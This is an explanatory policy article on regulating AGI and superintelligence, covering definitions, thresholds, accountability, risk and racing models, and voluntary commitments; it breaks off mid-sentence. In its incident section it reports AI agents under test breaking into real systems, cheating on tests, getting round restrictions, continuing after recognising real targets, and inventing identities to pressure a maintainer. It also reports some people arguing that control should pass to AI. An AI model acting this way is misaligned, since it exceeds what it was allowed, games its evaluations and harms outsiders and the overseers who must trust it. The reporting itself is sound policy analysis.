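# Regulating AGI and superintelligence: ethical risks, accountability and the danger of over-regulation

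## What do AGI, ASI and accountability mean in policy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in almost every intellectual field. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build AGI within the next decade, and governments are deciding what to require of them before and after they do. The options range from published ethical advice to criminal law. Some people fear that governments will do too little and that a poorly tested system will cause irreversible harm. Others fear over-regulation, meaning rules that do society more harm, through expense and lost benefits, than they prevent.

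Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. "Frontier" compares a model with other models, so a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. AGI and ASI compare AI with people, so their meaning depends on which people and which tasks are used for the comparison.

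### Definitions that overlap

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. That bar is lower than the one above, since the median person is not a skilled professional in most fields. The paper defines ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. For example, an ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more, and without a cut-off they could always win by building an ASI and giving it the problem. A program that is superhuman in only one field, such as the protein-structure predictor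 AlphaFold, does not qualify as ASI.

Other writers distinguish AGI from ASI differently. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with general abilities "comparable to or beyond human intelligence", so every ASI is also an AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, instead broadens "superintelligence". It applies the term to any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and to any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The "match or exceed" part of this definition is close to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI.

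Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. If that is the test, a company could build an AI exactly as able as people without violating the ban, whereas a ban on systems that "match" human ability would prohibit it.

### What a regulator can measure

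Loose definitions do little harm in research. Genewein and colleagues say they need only a large gap between AGI and ASI, and they use a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, to argue that such a gap makes sense. The score is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a real system, and no regulator could assemble the ten-year team of experts either.

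A legal definition of AGI or superintelligence has to be clear enough for a company's lawyers to apply before the company spends money on development, and for an official to prove in court that a system meets it. Cappelletti reports that some violations of the Sanders-Casar bill could bring up to 20 years in prison, and American courts refuse to enforce criminal statutes so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they forbid. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an attack on the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the related complaint that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. A developer could not safely ignore that reading, even if a court might reject it.

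Legislators therefore tend to rely on proxy measures, most commonly a compute threshold. A rule applies to a model if the computation used to train it exceeds a set number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data thus takes about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10²⁶ threshold in the frontier AI law that California enacted in 2025. The method is convenient because a developer can do this calculation before training begins. But compute is still a proxy, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that the amount needed for a given level of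 performance falls about threefold a year, so a fixed threshold may not keep covering the right models.

Regulators could instead test what a model can do. The best-known general measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less.

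Frontier models have improved quickly on this measure. In August 2025 METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its chart, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. It adds that a November 2026 update, which includes far longer tasks, shows some abilities still growing exponentially. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Genewein and colleagues cite achievements outside the test suite, including the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Models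 do less well at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, though they rated the newest models' attempts "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

So a long time horizon does not establish whether a model is an AGI, and the measurement has practical drawbacks as a legal test. It is made only after the developer has trained the model. The result depends partly on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Very long time horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because its test suite had too few tasks that long. If a law had set its threshold at 20 hours, for example, regulators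 would have had no reliable way to measure it for the next six months.

The third substitute is company size, usually measured by revenue. California's law, as enacted, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Accountants can check that figure, and the threshold spares start-ups and universities those duties. But revenue doesn't reliably indicate what a model can do, so legislators generally pair it with a compute or capability test.

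### From guideline to ban

Once a government has decided whom to regulate, it has to decide how firmly. The main instruments, from the weakest to the strongest, are these:

| Instrument | What it asks of a developer | What follows if the developer does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical guideline | To consider published principles | Criticism, at most |
| Voluntary commitment | To keep a public promise that it chose to make | Embarrassment and lost trust |
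| Disclosure duty | To tell a regulator or the public specified facts | A fine for silence or falsehood |
| Safety standard | To reach a set level of testing, security or performance | A fine, or an order to fix or withdraw the product |
| Licensing | To wait for a regulator's approval before acting | The unapproved release or training run is itself an offence |
| Ban | Not to build or release the system at all | Heavy fines or prison |

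Countries have started with policies of very different strictness. In their survey of national policies, published in May 2025, Koundouri and colleagues describe Australia and Israel as relying mainly on voluntary principles, while China required providers of generative AI to register and to control content. The EU had a single law that banned some uses, set graded duties for others and penalized violations of either. Sanders and Casar propose to use almost only the strictest instruments, at the top of the table. Their bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence, impose a temporary ban, or pause, on developing advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment.

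The table is ordered by how much choice developers keep, which is a poor guide to how much each measure improves safety. If officials approve every application, requiring approval may change a company's behaviour less than requiring disclosures that investors, insurers and journalists read.

### Accountability

Politicians of all parties want AI companies to be "accountable", but the word can mean almost anything. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, found the same problem in debates about the European Union, and called accountability one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

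Suppose a developer's model, working for a customer, comes across a password and uses it to enter a computer system that nobody had told it to touch. The developer reports the incident to a regulator. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the developer must also account for its own conduct by explaining which tests it ran before release, which safeguards it had in place, why they failed and when its staff first knew. The regulator, as the forum, must be able to press for more, for example by requesting the logs or asking whether other customers are using the same model, and it judges whether the developer acted properly. Consequences must be possible, such as a fine, an order to restrict the model or a published reprimand, but the process still counts as accountability if the regulator concludes that the developer did everything right.

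An arrangement that lacks any of these parts is not accountability. A developer that posts an account of the incident on its website has been transparent, but Bovens holds that transparency alone is not accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what the developer published. An office that receives the report but has no power to ask follow-up questions cannot hold the developer to account either. A disclosure duty, the third rung of the table, therefore supplies only the information that accountability requires.

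Under Bovens's definition, consequences can be informal, as when bad publicity ends a career, and the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens gives the example of national audit offices, which expose waste but usually leave it to parliament to act. Koundouri and colleagues found that Japan's approach lacked sanctions but allowed the government to name developers whose AI infringed human rights. Such naming could meet Bovens's test if it harmed the developer enough. Bovens also accepts that an actor can take on the obligation voluntarily, for instance by submitting to an audit. A company's promise may therefore create real accountability, provided that an outsider can question the company and that it faces consequences for breaking the promise.

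The forum needs more than legal powers. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a more recent scholarly work, divides the relationship into much the same three steps. It cites the political scientist Johan Olsen's argument that somebody has to establish the facts, assign causes and responsibility, and build the capacity to sanction. In the password case, a regulator without engineers who can read the logs would have to take the developer's explanation on trust.

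### The timing problem

Accountability in Bovens's sense is mostly about actors explaining what they have already done, although he notes that the prospect of having to explain can also make them more careful beforehand. For a technology whose effects are still unknown, this raises the question of when a government should step in.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change its course but does not know which changes it will need. By the time the harms are clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. AI is an unusually clear example, because a developer can easily decline to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but no government can recall them once thousands of people have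 copied them.

Rapid progress makes Collingridge's dilemma harder. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains in computing power per dollar (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times), then round down. At that rate, effective compute would grow about a hundredfold during the two years a bill might take to pass, leaving its drafters' picture of the technology out of date. They stress that such projections are uncertain. AI progress may equally run into limits by the end of the decade, in which case a strict early rule would have restrained a danger that never came. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct when they turn out wrong. For AI, that favours rules with review dates and thresholds that a regulator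 can adjust, along with steady measurement, which Genewein and colleagues call a relatively modest step that could greatly improve forecasts.

Koundouri and colleagues analysed official AI documents from the EU and eleven countries, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India and Japan, and reported that none of them addresses AGI. They also counted ten keywords. "Risk" and "safe" were among the most frequent, with "risk" making up almost 0.9% of all words in the Australian documents, while "liability" stayed below 0.2% in every country counted. These frequencies show which topics officials discuss, but they are weak evidence of legal force, since one short article can make a company liable for a great deal. "AGI" was not among the ten keywords, so the finding that the documents don't address it rests on the researchers' reading of them.

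They suggest two explanations for the silence. Lawmakers may believe that existing laws are adequate, or they may think that special laws can wait until an AGI exists. Waiting would mean regulating at the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when changing a technology is difficult and expensive. The belief that existing laws are adequate is more defensible than it sounds, because a law can cover a system without naming it. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts duties on general-purpose AI models whatever their makers call them, and an AGI trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would fall under its stricter rules. Still, Koundouri and colleagues concede that it is hard to judge whether current policies cover AGI without an agreed working definition.

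## Which risks call for rules, and why not leave them to developers?

A business that buys an AI coding assistant accepts some risk in return for the work it gets, and it can cancel the contract if the assistant fails. Many of the people whom advanced AI could harm never agreed to such an exchange. Some have never dealt with the developer, and the largest risks extend to almost everyone alive. Rules add the most where people can neither refuse a risk beforehand nor recover their losses afterwards, so the table sorts the main risks by who bears them.

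| Risk | Who bears it | What existing law reaches | What a national rule could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | Job applicants, borrowers and others whom an AI system assesses | Most of it, through discrimination law | Oblige firms to test for bias and keep the results |
| Lost livelihoods | Workers whom AI replaces | Notice and benefits, but rarely the replacement itself | Slow some deployments, or pay for retraining and income support |
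| Misuse for attacks | The attackers' victims | The attacker, but seldom the developer | Require safeguards and testing before release |
| Harm by autonomous agents | Outsiders whose property or systems an agent damages | Unsettled | Set standards for containment, monitoring and reporting |
| Concentration of power | Competitors, customers and eventually voters | Mergers and abuse of dominance, but not dominance as such | Open up the process by which officials and companies set standards |
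| Handing public decisions to AI | Everyone whom the decisions bind | Some fully automated decisions, mainly in Europe | Reserve named decisions for people |
| Loss of human control | Everyone, in every country | Compensation, if anyone is left to claim or pay it | Require containment, or limit how fast capabilities grow |

An American employer that rejects applicants because of their race or sex breaks the law whether a manager or a program made the choice. But applicants struggle to prove discrimination by a program because they seldom learn how it scored anyone else. A duty to test for bias would produce some evidence. A simple scoring program from ten years ago can discriminate as badly as the newest one, so a law that covered only frontier models above a compute threshold would miss much of the problem.

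When software replaces a worker, usually nobody has broken any law, and governments have mostly responded with income support and retraining. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that it may make sense to go further and slow or stop certain deployments to limit job disruption, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Customers would then wait longer for cheaper or better services, whereas income support leaves the technology in use and shares out the gain.

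Misuse is already a crime for the person who commits it, so prosecutors need no new law to charge someone like the hacker who used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites in October 2026 (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). But police often can't find or reach the attacker, while a developer can make attacks harder for all attackers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, generally wants government to react to harms after they appear, but he told Robert Wiblin that the use of AI for bioweapon research is "a real threat model, obviously". Legislators would have to draft a rule requiring developers to make misuse harder narrowly, because some of the same abilities are useful for defence. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, describes finding software flaws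 as a dual-use ability, and defenders were using it that autumn to repair core parts of the internet.

### Models that attacked real systems

Autonomous agents are AI systems that choose and carry out the steps of a task themselves. Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, three developers and a government institute disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. The testers were measuring how well the models could attack computer systems, and had generally switched off some of the safeguards included in customers' versions.

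In the most serious case, OpenAI's models got onto the internet during a test in which OpenAI had meant to keep them offline. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test questions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered systems used by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to its own models four days later.

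OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". Many of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but carried on for days because they misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, which may have taught them to do so. Its staff missed chances to intervene. In late May, one team saw agents reach the internet without permission, and after a monitoring alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

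OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, beginning in April. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they had no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environments. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model's aims match what its developer intends. That explanation fits the newest model best, since it stopped once it concluded that its target was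 real. It fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs that model recognised that the system was real and continued, although in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Meta's case resembled Anthropic's. Irregular had again left internet access open by mistake, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into the systems of an organisation that Meta hasn't named. It also made unauthorised changes there, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

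The fourth disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one sustained attempt to get harmful code into a public software project, in which an agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. It can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real.

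AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so nothing escaped, but its case is still the most useful for deciding what a rule should do. AISI sells no models and has no competitor to beat, yet it too gave the agents an open connection and had nobody watching the test as it ran. Testers with and without a commercial motive commonly used weak containment, so a binding standard for test environments could help even if every developer meant well. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards of this kind and for duties to contain models and disclose incidents. Disclosure matters because victims who don't know about an intrusion can't repair the damage or sue.

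Existing law may not cover these intrusions. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would probably have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the Act requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that no court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program intrudes on its own. Negligence, which requires only carelessness, may suit the facts better. British law may have a gap too, since Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that could do such harm should be an offence.

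Officials have so far relied on existing laws. State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in August that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The Iowa Attorney General, who led the group, said they had also asked the company to stop such tests until it could show that it had them under control. Alabama later issued a subpoena. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the subpoena cites only one state law, on deceptive trade practices, which is an odd fit for a break-in at another company.

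### Power and public decisions

Wiblin reports that Ball also worries that AI companies worth $50 trillion would create dangerous imbalances of power. Competition law only partly addresses this. American courts can stop a merger or punish a monopolist's abuses, but it is legal for a company to dominate a market by having the best product. Badly designed rules could also make the imbalances worse. In August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models with a small group of large companies, and declined to publish it. Nolan reports that smaller developers fear customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Publishing the criteria would reveal some of what the government tests for, but it would let smaller firms challenge terms that favour the largest.

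Power could also move from people to AI systems. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI profits would depend less on its citizens' work, and might listen to them less. In November 2026, the heads of AI companies publicly disagreed over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over this power.

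The main argument for handing control to AI is that it could save lives. If an AI could demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting avoidable deaths. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should logically prefer once statistics show they are safer. Amodei said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. Some defenders add that the aristocracy lost power as industry grew, and few people today regret it. Others are resigned to a handover. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule, doesn't want it to, and thinks it better than extinction.

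The opponents include Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, who wrote that "we should not be okay" with such a handover of control to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called the idea "terrible". Critics fear that a series of transfers, each of which looks sensible, will together leave people with no say. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that control will pass to AI without anyone needing to decide on it. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his prediction that people may soon no longer understand finance, politics or science. Ball objects to fatalism in the industry. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that people there agree on this future because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good.

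Governing differs from driving in ways that weaken the comparison with cars. Almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and anyone can count them. But much of government consists of choosing between aims on which people disagree, such as whom to tax and whom to protect, and no record of accuracy can show that an AI has chosen correctly. A city can also take a bad fleet of cars off the road, whereas a society that has forgotten how to run its institutions may be unable to take back control from AI. The comparison with aristocrats is also limited, because they lost power to other people rather than to AI.

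Amodei denied holding the view. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will, and said that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it. Castro observes that Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are close, and none of these executives has publicly defended government by AI.

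People still disagree about where a task ends and governing begins. Designing a drug is a task, but deciding which patients receive it first is a public choice. European data-protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. A national rule could go further by listing decisions, such as criminal sentences, that a person must make. Competition would create pressure to weaken such a list. According to Mills, Amodei argued in February that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

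### Why developers may go faster than society would choose

Developers face similar pressure from one another. A company that reaches a powerful model first may win most of the market. If its haste causes a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on other people. A rational developer could therefore take a risk that society would refuse, even if everyone who works there is conscientious.

Economists and philosophers have modelled such races for years. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much faster companies go when they race than they would under a common rule. The model follows three companies through a "takeoff", the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that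 surpasses human scientists in every field. It works like this:

1. Each company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent and safety 5 percent, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.
2. Each month carries some hazard of catastrophe. The hazard rises with the models' capability and with the pace of improvement, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. If *H* is the total over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so an *H* of about 1.39 means 75 percent.
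3. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. Gan calls the fall in *H* from one more month of delay the "value of a month", *V*. At full speed it is 0.083, or 8.3 percent.
4. A company accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least as large as a hurdle, which depends on what the company would lose by waiting.

The hurdle is where racing and cooperation part ways:

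- Under a common rule: *V* ≥ *r*
- For a company in a race: *V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Under a common rule all the companies slow down together, so nobody loses ground. The only drawback of delay is that the reward arrives later, so the hurdle for delay is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at *r* = 0.25 percent. A catastrophe would destroy the stakes of all *N* = 3 companies, but a company acting alone counts only its own third of the damage that its speed risks, which triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent. Delay would also give its rivals a better chance of winning the market. Gan sets *κ*, which measures how much a month's lead matters, at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The prize makes up half of the industry's value (*π* = 0.5). With two rivals, the contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent, and the hurdle comes to about 8.3 percent,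 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Each company therefore has reason to keep going at full speed, even when all would be better off slowing down together.

| Scenario in Gan's model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three companies race | 75% |
| One company slows to the common-rule pace and two do not | 57% |
| All race, but each must spend 25% of its computing on safety | 53.6% |
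| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 5.8% |
| The same rule, with 25% of computing spent on safety | 4.1% |

With no limit on delay, the common rule lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69 by cutting capability research to 0.06 percent of computing, close to a halt. A legislature seems more likely to pass the rule that adds at most a year, but that rule leaves the probability of catastrophe near one half.

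The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to spend 50 percent on research. The model therefore estimates what a common rule would change if real companies were racing this hard, but it can't show that they are. When Gan assumes a 25 percent probability at full speed instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and a racing company's hurdle is about 7 times the common one. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is lower still, at 5 to 10 percent. Below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the harm that each company ignores are enough to explain the assumed pace in the model, without a contest for the prize.

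The result also depends on whether waiting makes AI safer. If time brought no new safety knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and in the model the racing companies would not slow down, nor would a common rule require them to. The model assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does and that each company's research share stays fixed throughout. It also leaves out foreign rivals, so a national rule that left a strong foreign company free to race would presumably achieve less than the table suggests. Gan counts only what the companies themselves stand to gain or lose. Catastrophic losses to everyone else would justify going slower, while the benefits customers lose by waiting would justify going faster.

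In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies volunteered for safety audits but accepted no limit on speed. Gan finds that such audits would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by speeding up. Even if audits raised the share of computing each company uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Risk would still fall by more than 20 points, which is a good reason to have audits, though Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

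The model also implies a trade-off between two of the risks in the first table. With two companies instead of three, research falls to 11 percent of computing and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53 percent. A regulator could therefore speed up the race by breaking up a dominant developer to spread power, but tolerating a duopoly for safety would leave a great deal of power in few hands.

### The restraints developers already face

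Opponents of new rules reply that developers are harmed more by their own mistakes than such models assume. Business customers don't want to buy a system that might attack somebody. After the summer's incidents, the analyst Patrick Moorhead said that trust in frontier models had eroded and that he expected the developers to lose business over it (Osmonbekov 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). OpenAI delayed training runs and the release of its Astra model. Anthropic searched its own records without being ordered to and published what it found. The attorneys general acted within weeks under existing laws. There is also some theoretical support in a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), cited by Gan, in which two firms race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high.

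Ball also told Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", in that the public feels a harm and its representatives respond. Rules written beforehand rest on guesses about which harms will come, and a wrong guess also does harm. Collingridge described this difficulty of predicting harms.

These pressures seem to work once an incident is public, but they are much weaker before then. OpenAI had as much reputation to lose in June as in August, and its staff still let the evaluation continue. Two of the organisations that Claude models entered would have had no reason to complain if Anthropic had kept quiet. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide their capabilities from each other, which is an argument for disclosure rules even for people who trust the market. Customers also mostly protect themselves. A bank choosing a model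 will ask whether it endangers the bank, but has less reason to care whether it endangers other people's servers.

For the largest risks, it may be impossible to respond after the harm occurs, and the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent because a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer worth $1 trillion that takes a small risk of causing $10 trillion of damage can lose at most $1 trillion.

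## What have guidelines and voluntary commitments achieved?

Governments have so far responded to most of these risks with advice and agreements rather than law. Ethical guidelines describe what a responsible company would do, such as testing a system for bias or letting a person overrule it, but companies decide how far to follow them. The best-known international examples are the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019 and the longer recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Neither carries a penalty. They have mainly given lawmakers a shared vocabulary. The EU's AI Act, for instance, defines an "AI system" in words close to the OECD's.

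### How advice gains force

Guidelines have more effect when ignoring them has consequences. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and made following them a condition of its grants. Companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines, but many complied anyway because biologists had come to see them as normal practice. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on laboratories there.

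AI guidelines can gain force in similar ways. Governments buy a great deal of software and can favour suppliers that follow their advice. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, warns that developers who decline a voluntary federal review of their models may find it harder to win government contracts.

When somebody sues a company for carelessness, the court can also use well-known guidelines as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. Texas goes further and lets a company accused of breaking its 2025 AI law defend itself by showing that it followed a voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. Promises can also have unintended legal effects, since a company that advertises safety measures it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers.

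Legislators sometimes turn voluntary commitments into legal requirements. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and California's 2025 frontier law made publication compulsory for large developers. By then legislators could read existing frameworks and judge what a company could reasonably produce.

### Japan, India and Singapore

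These three countries have all preferred guidelines to a general AI law with heavy penalties, but they use them differently.

| Country | Guideline | Approach | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *AI Guidelines for Business* (2024, since updated) | Ten principles, with separate advice for developers, providers and business users | A 2025 law that lets the government investigate and advise, without fines |
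| India | *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) | Seven principles, among them "innovation over restraint" | Existing laws on data, online content and consumer protection |
| Singapore | *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) | Practical steps for companies that deploy agents | Existing laws, and free testing tools from the government |

Japan's guidelines have the widest scope, since they apply to everyone from the company that trains a system to the business that uses it. India's guidelines recommend against a separate AI law for now, on the grounds that existing statutes cover most harms. They also recommend a national database of AI incidents and narrow amendments where the statutes fall short. In February 2026 India made one such change, requiring labels on AI-generated content. It also hosted an international AI summit that month. MeriTalk reports that the closing declaration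 stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the first summit, in Britain in 2023, had focused heavily on safety.

Singapore's framework is the narrowest and most practical. It advises companies to limit which tools and data an agent can access, make its actions traceable, and decide when a person must approve the next step. It appeared six months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but following it might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI already meant to keep those models offline but failed. Advice is much less useful to a company that carries out a precaution badly than to one that hasn't thought of it.

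### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Commitments are easier to check than guidelines because named companies made them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the Biden White House. These included testing models before release, publishing the models' limitations, letting outsiders report flaws and protecting unreleased weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

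*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. It broke each commitment into specific criteria and gave each company a percentage score based on public evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

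A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security that it doesn't discuss publicly would score badly. Companies have some reason to keep security arrangements private, because the details would help thieves, but they could let an outsider inspect their defences and publish only the verdict. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they keep their promises, in a form that others can verify. Some of the 16, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly build business software, so promises written for frontier models fitted them poorly, which may have lowered the average score.

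A high score does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI scored highest, and a year later its models carried out the most serious of the intrusions disclosed in the summer of 2026. The study measured what companies disclosed about their safeguards, not whether those safeguards would work. It also does not show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, since many of these companies already tested their models and published research before the White House asked them to.

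The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the companies' promises as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. President Biden issued the order in October 2023, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier models.

### An early look at new models

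Trump's administration came back to voluntary agreements in 2026 with a narrower aim. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials began to consider testing such models before release. In May, when the press reported these plans, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed them as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", as Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, records. The order that Trump signed on 2 June left the decision to take part with the companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the order's text, and it provides for the following process:

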